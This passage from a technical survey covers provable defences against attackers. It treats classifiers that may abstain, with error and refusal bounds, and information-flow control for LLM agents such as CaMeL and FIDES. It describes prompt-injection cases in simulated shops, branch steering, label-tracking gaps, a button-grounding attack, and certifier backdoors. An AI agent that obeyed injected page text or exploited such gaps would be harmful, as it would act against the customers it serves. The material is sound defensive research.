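A model that must answer every input can't have a guarantee against this attacker. Some inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the data doesn't determine the right answer. The attacker can also find a familiar input that the model gets wrong, as in the test set attack, and submit it thousands of times. A filter that classifies 99% of ordinary images correctly would then be wrong about almost everything it received.

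Refusing helps only if the model can choose which inputs to refuse after seeing them. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the correct answer is "yes" for numbers inside one unknown interval and "no" for all others.

Suppose the training data labels 40, 50 and 60 "yes", and 20 and 80 "no". Every number from 40 to 60 must be "yes", and every number up to 20 or from 80 up must be "no". The model can abstain on numbers between 20 and 40 and between 60 and 80, and never make a mistake.

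Now suppose the training data contains only "no" labels, at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The interval could lie in any of the gaps. A model that refused to answer for any number in a gap would refuse nearly everything, but one that always answered "no" would fail if the interval lay between 30 and 40 and an attacker sent a thousand numbers from that gap.

The solution is to look at the whole batch of unlabelled inputs before answering. If a gap in the training data contains more than, say, five inputs, the model refuses to answer on them. It answers "no" everywhere else. The interval can't contain a training number labelled "no", so it fits inside a single gap, and the model makes at most five mistakes. Ordinary inputs rarely cluster in one gap, so the model seldom refuses them.

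The guarantee therefore limits two quantities:

- **Errors:** the share of the batch that the model answers wrongly, whoever wrote the inputs.
- **Refusals on ordinary inputs:** the share of an honest batch that the model would refuse.

This guarantee doesn't limit refusals on inputs the attacker wrote, and no useful guarantee could. If an attacker fills the batch with inputs unlike any in the training data, refusing all of them may be the only way to avoid mistakes. But the amount the attacker changed still limits the total refusal rate. If the attacker replaces 30% of an honest batch, and the model would have refused 2% of the original, it refuses at most 32% of the altered batch.

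### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of rule with an algorithm called Rejectron. It assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class, such as all linear classifiers.

1. Choose a rule h that fits all the labelled training examples.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled inputs, any of which the attacker may have written.
3. Search the class for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the batch's unrefused inputs as possible.
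4. If the two rules disagree on more than a chosen share of the batch, such as 2%, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 3.
5. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the remaining inputs.

With a threshold of 2%, each repeat refuses more than 2% of the batch, so there can be fewer than 50 repeats.

The limit on errors follows from the stopping condition. The correct rule fits the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 3. If h were wrong on more than 2% of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm couldn't have stopped. This argument holds for any batch, so the limit holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and h.

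The limit on ordinary refusals holds because Rejectron never refuses a training example. Honest inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a region with no training examples is unlikely to contain many honest inputs. The proof also needs a limit on how flexible the rules are, because the algorithm chooses the region it refuses after seeing the data. If it could choose any region, it could always find one that avoided the training examples and covered everything else.

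The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension 2 because they can label two numbers in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. Linear classifiers with nine numerical features have VC dimension 10.

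With n training examples and a batch of n inputs, both quantities are at most about

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)),

with high probability. For d = 10 and a million training examples, this is about 2%. For 10,000 examples it is about 17%, which would be too high for most uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can do much better, because the sum of the two quantities must be at least a constant times √(d/n). In ordinary learning without an attacker, error falls in proportion to d/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so protection against an unlimited attacker requires far more data.

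Needing a batch is also a practical restriction. A retailer could check the day's reviews together each night, but its shopping assistant can't wait for that check before answering a customer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a late check can still be useful, for example when an image detector has to answer immediately but a daily run can flag suspicious images for inspection.

### Rejecting a whole batch

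*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a simpler kind of learner, which accepts or rejects the batch as a whole. If it accepts, its error on the batch's distribution must be low. It must accept if that distribution is the same as the training distribution, and may reject otherwise.

This seems to require less than what Rejectron does, which is to decide about each input. It would also be easier to abuse, since a spammer who sent a small part of the day's messages could give the learner grounds to reject all of them.

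*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that learning with the option to reject whole batches is as hard as learning with the option to refuse individual inputs, up to a reasonable amount of extra computation, when the training data can have any distribution. The proof converts a learner that rejects batches into one that refuses individual inputs. When the learner rejects a batch, it has detected a difference between the batch and the training data, which gives a weak clue about which of the two any single input came from. The method combines many such clues to divide the possible inputs into regions. It refuses inputs in regions that contain far more of the batch than of the training data, and uses the learner's answers in regions where the learner accepts.

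The equivalence also shows that the simpler task is computationally hard. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient method would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for linear classifiers that works if the learner can ask, before it sees the batch, for the correct labels of inputs it chooses. A company with staff to label examples might be able to provide these labels.

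### Answering one input at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, removed the need for a batch. Suppose the retailer's model has to decide whether each customer message reports a safety fault. Before the first message, nature or the attacker fixes the correct rule and the distribution of honest messages. Each round then has four steps:

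1. The attacker decides whether to inject a message in this round.
2. If so, the attacker writes anything. If not, a random honest message arrives.
3. The model answers "fault" or "no fault", or refuses.
4. The model receives the correct label but isn't told whether the attacker wrote the message.

Mistakes count against the model in every round, but refusals count only in clean rounds, where the message was honest. The model can therefore refuse any number of injected messages without penalty. The problem is difficult because the model receives no feedback on which of its refusals counted.

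The benefit of refusing is clearest when the correct answer is "yes" for every number above an unknown cut-off. An attacker can always choose a number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", so a model that had to answer could be wrong every time. The model can avoid all mistakes by refusing every number in that gap. It also rarely refuses honest numbers, because the gap shrinks as honest examples arrive. The bound of Goel and colleagues implies that it would refuse fewer than 30 honest numbers on average over a million rounds.

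This cautious strategy fails for intervals. If every label so far has been "no", the interval could still lie in any gap between the points seen, so the model would have to keep abstaining. It has to risk an occasional mistake, but should do so only when a mistake would rule out many of the remaining possibilities.

### How the proof limits mistakes and refusals

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) gives the best current bounds. Its simplest method assumes that the operator knows the distribution of honest inputs.

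The method keeps a list of the rules that are still possible and gives the list a score that measures how much they disagree. Let ρₖ be the probability that the remaining rules can label k random honest inputs in all 2ᵏ ways. The score is

1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d,

where β is a number the operator chooses. The sum stops at d because the rules can't label any larger set in every way.

For each new input, the method computes what the score would be if the label were "yes" and if it were "no". If both are more than three-quarters of the current score, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the higher score. After a mistake, it removes every rule that gave the wrong answer.

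A mistake means that the correct label was the one with the lower score, so the score falls by at least a quarter. It starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and can't fall below 1, because the correct rule always stays on the list. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The method refuses only when neither label would give it much information. This requires that, for many of the sets the rules can label in every possible way, the rules can still do so after the input is added. Each of these larger sets has β times as much weight in the score, so if many honest inputs could enlarge sets this way, the score would already be much higher than it is. The chance of refusing an honest input is therefore at most 2/β in any round.

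With a million rounds, a VC dimension of 10 and β equal to one million, the score starts at about 10⁶⁰ or less, and reducing it by a quarter 480 times brings it down to about 1. The model therefore makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two clean refusals. These bounds hold even if the attacker writes almost every input and reacts to each answer. The earlier method of Goel and colleagues, which tracked the probabilities ρₖ one at a time, gives bounds of about 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean refusals for the same case.

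But knowing the distribution is a very strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the model has to know these probabilities exactly, and that the obvious way to estimate them would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds and d = 10, Tᵈ is 10⁶⁰.

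### When nobody knows what honest data looks like

Without that knowledge, the model has to learn about honest inputs from a history that includes the attacker's inputs. Edelman and Goel proved that this makes the problem much harder, even for a class with VC dimension 1.

In a simplified version of the construction, the attacker divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws its inputs at random from its own set of 1,000 items, exactly one of which is labeled "yes". One block, chosen at random, contains the honest inputs, and the attacker injects the inputs in all the others. The blocks look alike, so the model can't tell which one is honest.

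Until the "yes" item in a block appears, answering "no" has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a mistake. Refusing has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a clean refusal, because one block in 1,000 is honest. Whatever the model does, the expected total of mistakes and clean refusals over a million rounds is about 1,000, up to a constant factor. Over T rounds, the total grows in proportion to √T. A model that knew the honest distribution could avoid this by refusing everything outside the honest block.

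Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension d when the honest distribution is unknown. They assumed that the attacker chooses all the injected inputs, and when to inject them, before the first round. Over T rounds, their method can keep both mistakes and clean refusals growing at a rate of about T^(3/4), which is slower than T. But the bound on refusals also contains a factor of d² and a power of log T. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is about 250 million before constants, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

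Blanchard and colleagues reduced both quantities to the order of √(dT) and proved that no method can achieve a better rate. Their method replaces the probabilities in the score with a count of the sets of past inputs that the rules could label in every possible way while still matching all the other labels in the history. Counting is safer than estimating a probability from the history, because an attacker could distort the estimate by injecting thousands of copies of one input.

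In this version the score can grow, but each new example multiplies it by at most 1 + β, where β is now small. Each mistake still cuts the score by at least a quarter, so the growth limits the number of mistakes.

The proof limits refusals by showing that at most about 2d/β inputs in a history would be refused if they came last. Honest inputs arrive in random order, so once many have arrived, the latest is unlikely to be one of these. With d = 10 and β = 0.003, 2d/β is about 6,700, so after 700,000 honest inputs the chance of refusing the next one is below 1%.

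This step is valid only if the attacker chooses the injections in advance. If the attacker reacts to honest inputs, reordering those inputs would also change the injections, and the comparison would no longer work.

The table compares the results for a million rounds and a VC dimension of 10.

| Method | Honest distribution | Attacker | Mistakes | Average clean refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | Can react | About 1,400 | 60 |
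| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | Can react | 480 | 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | Plans in advance | Order of 32,000 | No useful bound |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Plans in advance | Order of 3,000 | Order of 3,000 |

The figures in the last two rows leave out large constant factors. For the method in the last row, the explicit limit on mistakes is about 21,500, and the paper doesn't give the constant for refusals. A simpler version has explicit formulas for both. With the same settings, it makes at most about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 clean refusals on average, or 1.1% and 3.9% of the rounds. The proven minimum for the two combined is only about three, so "tight" refers only to how the totals grow. With 100 times as many rounds, both the upper limits and the minimum would be about ten times as large.

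An operator can also make fewer mistakes by accepting more clean refusals, or the reverse. Up to constant factors, the product of the two counts stays at about dT, which is ten million here. Cutting mistakes from 3,000 to 1,000 would therefore raise clean refusals from 3,000 to about 10,000.

For attackers who react, Blanchard and colleagues have results only for certain classes, including linear classifiers. The rates are similar, but the bound for p features includes a factor of p⁵ × (log T)⁵. With nine features and a million rounds, that factor is about 30 billion, so the bound is useful only for much longer sequences.

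### What the proofs assume

The attacker can write any input but can't choose its label. This assumption is realistic when the label comes from something the attacker can't influence. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch, starts work on that basis, and then gets the label from the branch the program actually takes. The assumption is less realistic for the retailer if the labels come from customers, since a seller could write a message and then lie about what it meant.

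Even honest disagreement about labels weakens the guarantee. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong about a share q of the training data and of the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can then guarantee that errors and ordinary refusals both stay below √(q/8), which is 5% when q is 2%.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extended the sequential model to labels with random noise. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allowed the attacker to choose every label. The guarantee then limits how many more mistakes the model makes than the best single rule in the class. Both this excess and the number of refusals on clean inputs can grow at about T^(2/3), even if the attacker reacts.

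Comparing the model with the best rule is a weakness of the guarantee. If an attacker puts false labels on 200,000 of a million inputs, the correct rule disagrees with 200,000 labels, and the guarantee may allow the model as many mistakes. To guarantee good performance, the operator needs a limit on how many labels the attacker can falsify, as with the poisoned labels discussed earlier.

The other methods also assume that the correct rule stays the same and belongs to the chosen class. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this assumption would fail for an illegal-image detector if the law changed. For the retailer, it would fail if managers began treating a clicking lid as a safety fault.

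The guarantee also assumes that honest inputs keep the same distribution. If the retailer starts selling in another country, the new customers' messages may look as unfamiliar as an attacker's. The model could refuse most of them without breaking the guarantee, which covers only inputs like the earlier honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals could fall mainly on groups missing from the training data, and say that collecting more varied data is better in such cases.

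Blanchard and colleagues proved nearly the same bounds for a model that might never receive the right label for an input it refused, for instance because nobody looked at the message again. But the model still needs feedback on its mistakes. If it wrongly labels a message "no fault" and nobody checks, it can't correct its list of rules.

Most of these methods would also take too long to run. Calculating the scores typically takes time exponential in the VC dimension. Rejectron is faster, but it has to find the best rule in the class for any set of labels. Klivans and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

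### What carries over to neural networks

The bounds are of little use for large neural networks, because a network's VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as its number of parameters. For a network with a VC dimension of one billion, Rejectron's formula gives a limit below 100% only with more than 70 billion labelled examples. Montasser's results cover some networks, made of units that output only 0 or 1, but don't provide a practical way to train one.

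Comparing a batch with the training data can still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters, using classifiers trained on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters. Their simulated attacker found one image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel slightly in each copy. Half of the test set were these copies, and the rest were ordinary letters.

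The experiments used a simplified version of Rejectron that lacks the original's guarantee. It trained a second model to tell the test inputs from the training data, then refused the inputs that most clearly belonged to the test set. At a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on the inputs it answered and refused few ordinary letters.

They compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns during training which inputs to refuse. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% under attack. Because it judged each image separately, it couldn't detect that the attacker kept sending copies of an image it misclassified. When the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters instead of an attacker's copies, its error rate was only 0.81%. Judging inputs one by one may therefore be enough when the data changes naturally but not when someone is looking for mistakes.

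Thousands of near-identical copies are unusually easy to spot. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) reports that slightly altered images of traffic signs got past a version of Rejectron used with a standard image network and caused many errors. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) likewise report in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the approach performed poorly in a realistic deep-learning setting under a stronger attack, but they still see promise in combining refusals with access to the whole batch.

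Florian Tramèr studied models that can refuse inputs but don't see them in a batch. Tramèr showed that if such a model reliably refuses altered inputs or answers them correctly, it could be converted into a robust model that always answers, given enough computing time. Building a reliable model that can refuse is therefore not fundamentally easier than building one that always answers, which casts doubt on claims that a simple detector has solved the problem. Tramèr's argument doesn't cover models that see a batch, because the batch gives them extra information.

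### Attackers who want the model to refuse

An attacker may be able to harm the retailer just by making the model abstain. If refused messages go to the retailer's staff and each takes two minutes to read, 10,000 strange messages create 333 hours of work. The sequential model includes no penalty for those refusals, even though the retailer has to pay for the staff's time.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that attackers can also cause refusals in systems that check each answer with a certifier. They planted a backdoor whose trigger stopped the certifier from confirming that the answer was robust, so the system abstained even if the model's answer hadn't changed. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of answers the certifier could confirm by up to 95 percentage points. The certificates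 remained valid. Existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

The damage depends on what happens after a refusal. Lorenz and colleagues point out that the fallback usually has limited time or money. An attacker can overwhelm a team of people, or force the system to rely on worse answers if the fallback is a simpler model. An operator who expects such attacks has to design the fallback to handle every input, not just the few that the model normally refuses.

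The guarantees in this section partly answer the objection, because they limit refusals of honest inputs however many inputs the attacker injects. In the example with a known distribution, the attacker could send 900,000 messages and still cause only two refusals of honest ones on average, whereas a certifier that abstains has no such limit. But refused honest messages may still have to wait behind the attacker's in the same queue. The limit also doesn't protect a message that an honest customer wrote and an attacker then altered, since the proof counts it as the attacker's.

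Refusing sometimes does little harm. The processor in the earlier example waits until the branch condition has been computed, as it would have done without a prediction. The retailer could leave a refused review unpublished until somebody has time to read it. A self-driving car that refuses to interpret a road sign has no equally harmless fallback.

The model alone can't limit the number of forced refusals when attackers can write whatever they like, but the retailer could limit how many messages each account can send. With a limit of five a day, an attacker would need 2,000 accounts to send 10,000 messages in a day.

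## Limiting what untrusted data can influence

A retailer can stop a seller's web page from changing an order's destination or quantity, even if it cannot stop the page from misleading its shopping assistant. The software around the model enforces this guarantee by controlling what the model reads and checking each action before carrying it out. The guarantee holds regardless of how many pages the attacker writes or what they contain, but it covers only the outputs the retailer has chosen to protect.

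### Non-interference

Let t be the trusted data that a system receives, such as the customer's request, and u the untrusted data, such as retrieved web pages. Let P(t, u) be a protected output, such as the delivery address for an order. The system has non-interference for that output if

P(t, u) = P(t, u′) for every t, u and u′.

No change to the untrusted data can then affect the protected output. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them the definition requires the probability of each possible output to stay the same.

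Unlike an ε certificate, non-interference holds even if the attacker replaces all the untrusted data, but it protects a narrower output, such as which action the system takes, for whom and with which data. Its definition compares every possible version of the untrusted data with every other, so it doesn't need an untampered original. Certified retrieval protects the answer itself, but only while few of the retrieved passages are malicious.

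Non-interference is easy to achieve by giving up something useful. If an assistant can't place orders, or never reads web pages, then a malicious page can't make it send an order to the wrong address. It is harder to guarantee this for an assistant that does both.

The idea long predates language models. In 1977, Kenneth Biba described a security model that sorts data and users into integrity levels and prevents lower-level data from corrupting anything at a higher level. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined non-interference as a form of secrecy, in which the outputs seen by a user without clearance do not depend on secret data. Swapping the roles gives the version above, in which the protected output does not depend on what an untrusted party writes. *SPA* (2026) explains how Biba's rule applies to AI agents, systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions.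 Under this rule, low-integrity data should not influence an action that requires higher-integrity inputs.

### Why a language model can't provide the separation

In a prompt injection, text that a model reads works as a command. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) gives an example from a simulated shop. A customer asked an assistant to buy a smart watch, and one of the watch's reviews contained a message, signed with the customer's name, telling the assistant to buy another product first. The assistant looked up that product, noted that it was a pair of running shoes and not a watch, and put it in the cart anyway.

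Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix, because they predict each token from the instructions and data together. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

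David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. The recommended response is to limit the system's actions with ordinary software, on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a seller's page couldn't place an order for the customer, because the seller has no right to do so.

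### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the pages

An assistant can follow this rule and still place orders if it divides the work between two models. Simon Willison proposed this design, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, such as a search engine or an ordering system, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns a value, but has no tools.

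CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a fixed program. The privileged model writes this program from the user's request before the system reads anything else, and ordinary software then runs it (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026). Untrusted text can supply values to the program but can't add or change its steps.

Suppose a customer asks the shopping assistant to find the quietest kettle under $40 and send one to their home. The privileged model could write this program:

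1. Search the web for quiet kettles and store the pages.
2. Ask the quarantined model which product in those pages is the quietest, and store its answer.
3. Look up that product in the retailer's price list, and stop if it costs $40 or more.
4. Order one of that product for delivery to the customer's saved address.

One of the pages contains an instruction to order five descaling kits and send them to a different address. Only the quarantined model reads the page, and it can't place orders. The worst it can do is return the wrong product in step 2. The program would then order one unwanted item for less than $40 and send it to the customer's home, or order nothing. The page can therefore influence the choice of product, but the delivery address and quantity have non-interference.

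CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks a policy before the program uses a tool. The chosen product came from web pages, so it is untrusted. If the retailer's policy accepts only trusted values, CaMeL blocks the order. A looser policy could accept an untrusted product as long as the address and quantity are trusted.

These checks matter because a fixed program can still give an attacker too much freedom. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on simulated banking tasks. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the program could carry out whatever instructions it found in the file. With the policy checks switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the action.

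### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the planning model choose its steps one at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES is built around integrity labels, which mark each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them is. The system can also use a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written the data. If Ann and Bob can edit one document and Bob and Carol can edit another, the label on a summary of both lists all three. A separate confidentiality label records who is allowed to read the data.

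For the kettle order, FIDES would work as follows:

1. The customer's request enters the planning model's context, which is everything the model has been given to read so far. The context is trusted.
2. The model calls the search tool. The pages are untrusted, so FIDES stores them and gives the model only a name for them.
3. The model asks an isolated second model to pick the quietest kettle from the stored pages. FIDES stores the answer under another name and labels it untrusted.
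4. The model asks to order the product stored under that name, for delivery to the saved address.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the actual product and checks the labels against the retailer's policy. It places the order only if the policy allows it.

The model decided to place an order without reading any of the pages, so the decision is trusted even though the product is not. A policy can treat the two differently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent may send a message only if both the decision to send it and the recipient are trusted, but the text may come from a web search.

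The planning model can also read the stored pages. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later action that requires a trusted decision. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels in a similar way. A model that handles untrusted data can use tools freely until it reads that data, whereas the dual-LLM pattern never lets such a model use tools.

Both approaches are moving into commercial software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that developers can use FIDES in the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft has also described prototypes based on its GitHub Copilot command-line tool.

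### What the proofs cover

Labels that are passed on only when data is copied can miss the influence that untrusted data has through a program's decisions. Suppose a program starts with "order approved" set to yes and changes it to no only if the seller's web page reports a fault. If the seller leaves a fault out, the program never changes it to no, and the value keeps its trusted label even though the seller influenced it.

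Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL, using an example program that reveals whether a bank balance is above a threshold. CaMeL updated a variable's label only when the program actually changed the variable. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could make it count as trusted.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, which blocks direct flows of confidential data but does not cover influence through the agent's decisions, so an observer can learn something from which tools the agent uses. They considered full non-interference, a stronger property, too restrictive because an agent that had read anything confidential could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

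Garby and colleagues proved non-interference for every program in a small programming language they designed for agents, including programs a language model writes while the agent is running, and the proofs were verified with the proof checker Lean. If a program makes no exceptions to the label rules, the policies hold even when an attacker fully controls the model. The developer still has to label every data source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

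The theorem doesn't guarantee that a program will finish. An attacker might be able to prevent the kettle order by supplying a page that causes an error, even if no page can change the delivery address.

### The cost in completed tasks

Policy checks block some legitimate actions as well as attacks. Costa and colleagues measured this effect using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in four settings. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

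| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

No attacks succeeded against either agent with checks, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. The ordinary agent lost so many tasks because it reads every tool's results directly, so one untrusted email makes its whole context untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, in which labels spread until they no longer distinguish one piece of data from another. FIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the context. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled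 the stored data.

Stronger models handle the extra steps better. With o1, a model built for multi-step reasoning, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. With the checks off, it trailed the ordinary agent by only 6.3 points.

More recent tests also found that CaMeL completes far fewer tasks with its policies on. Garby and colleagues ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of them with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Their own agent, Randori, completed 75% with its checks on. With so few tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about 20 to 25 percentage points. The two systems also enforce different rules, because Randori can make exceptions for untrusted data that a task needs. In tests with two other models, removing that option lowered Randori's completion rate by about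 10 to 12 percentage points.

Giving the planning model information about the policies could avoid some of the loss. If opening a page would block a later payment, the model can then look for another way to get the page's information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that such a planner, called Prudentia, completed more tasks and needed less human help than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving the planner this information.

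### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo favours systems that plan everything first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan in response to what it read. They wrote 60 new tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such changes. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first.

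CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models that Li and colleagues report in their main results. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that can't finish any task gives an attacker little to exploit. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, a defence that starts with a plan but can revise it, GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

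The zero may partly reflect missing policies. *AutoDojo* (2026) did not test CaMeL on these tasks because that would have required writing extensive policies for each of the three settings. Li and colleagues attribute the zero to the fixed program, which can't account for a step that becomes necessary only after the agent has opened a page.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, avoid this problem by writing a new short program for every action. Their agent operates websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Before each action, software covers the untrusted parts of the page, such as reviews and adverts. The planning model sees only the rest, and writes a program that fixes two functions:

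- g, the question to ask about the covered content
- f, the way in which the answer can affect the next action.

An isolated model then reads the covered content and answers the question. With t for the trusted part of the page and u for the untrusted part, the agent's action has to satisfy

action = f(t, g(u)).

Two versions of a review that give the same answer must therefore lead to the same action. If g ignores the review altogether, this requirement is ordinary non-interference.

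Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a review into a product's description, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into the title instead. The program has already fixed the description as the place to type, and the review can supply only the text. A separate model finds the description box without seeing the review or any adverts, so neither can redirect the click.

This last protection matters because Choudhary and colleagues broke a version of CaMeL for computer use by attacking the model that locates buttons. The program correctly specified the upvote button on one post, but misleading content on the page caused the agent to click the downvote button on another post in four out of five runs.

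Across 400 website tasks and three models, including Claude Opus 5, the replanning agent completed 53.55% of tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the computer-use version of CaMeL. This is strong evidence that replanning can recover most of the lost tasks. The gap with CaMeL may be exaggerated, because CaMeL did all its planning with the older GPT-5, while the replanning agent planned with the newer models. The replanning agent also took about three times as long as the unprotected one. The tests included no attackers, so the case for its security depends on the proof and on the software covering everything an attacker could write.

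### False answers and wrong labels

None of these systems check whether untrusted content is true. If a seller's page falsely describes a noisy kettle as silent, the quarantined model may choose it, and the program will treat that choice like any other answer. Costa and colleagues describe an email that causes the isolated model to return an empty summary, which the agent still sends to the right person, as the policy requires.

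False content can also affect which of the planned steps the agent takes. Suppose the customer asks for kettle A, or kettle B if A is out of stock. The program needs a branch for each case, and B's seller can falsely state on a web page that A has sold out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and warns that it could send an agent to a malicious website. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this attack, because every step the agent takes is already in the plan.

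The retailer could reduce these risks by taking important facts from its own records. For example, it could check its stock records instead of a web page before choosing between A and B. This doesn't help with information available only from outside sources, such as how noisy a new kettle is.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels, and a benchmark can make labelling look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This gave them a clear baseline for testing the policy checks, but a real operator has no list of every place where an attacker might write. The retailer's price list might seem trustworthy because staff maintain it, yet its product names may come from sellers. A hash check can't show whether the text is trustworthy, because a seller's text can also match its hash.

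*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system in which website owners mark the untrusted parts of their pages. The retailer could do this for reviews on its own site. But it couldn't rely on a seller to mark a misleading product page on the seller's site, so it would have to treat the whole page as untrusted.

Run-time labels also don't cover data that influenced the model during training. For example, fake reviews in the training set could have biased the privileged model toward kettle B. If that model writes "order kettle B" into the program, the product counts as trusted because it came from the model and not from a web page. To claim non-interference for training data too, the retailer would need a privileged model that was never trained on reviews. A general-purpose model trained on scraped web pages would have the same problem.

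### Exceptions with narrow data types

Some requests make sense only if untrusted data can influence an action. In a test case from *SecPO* (2026), a customer asks an assistant to check the rating of some running shoes they have just bought and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. Other people's ratings have to determine whether the assistant places an order, so strict non-interference would make the task impossible.

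An operator can let untrusted data affect a protected output by making an explicit exception, called an endorsement. The safest endorsements reveal as little of that data as possible. For example, the planning model needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether the shoes' rating is below 4.0, not the text of the reviews. An attacker who posts fake ratings can change that answer from no to yes, but can't use it to deliver an instruction.

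FIDES can include the type of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight options at most three, while free text has no such limit. A policy can then allow an action that depends on an untrusted yes or no but block one that depends on untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues didn't use these restricted answers in their main experiments, so the completion rates above don't measure how well restricted answers work.

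Limiting the number of bits restricts how many outcomes the attacker can choose between, but not how harmful they are. A single yes or no could decide whether the assistant buys a $100 pair of shoes, or whether it transfers someone's savings. For the shoe request, the customer's spending limit reduces the possible damage more than the limit on the answer's size does. If the assistant also relies on untrusted pages to choose the new pair, it needs another exception.

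Small exceptions can also add up. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside its label tracking. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. If nothing limited the number of retries, 20 attempts could reveal a six-digit passcode, because 20 yes-or-no answers allow about a million combinations.

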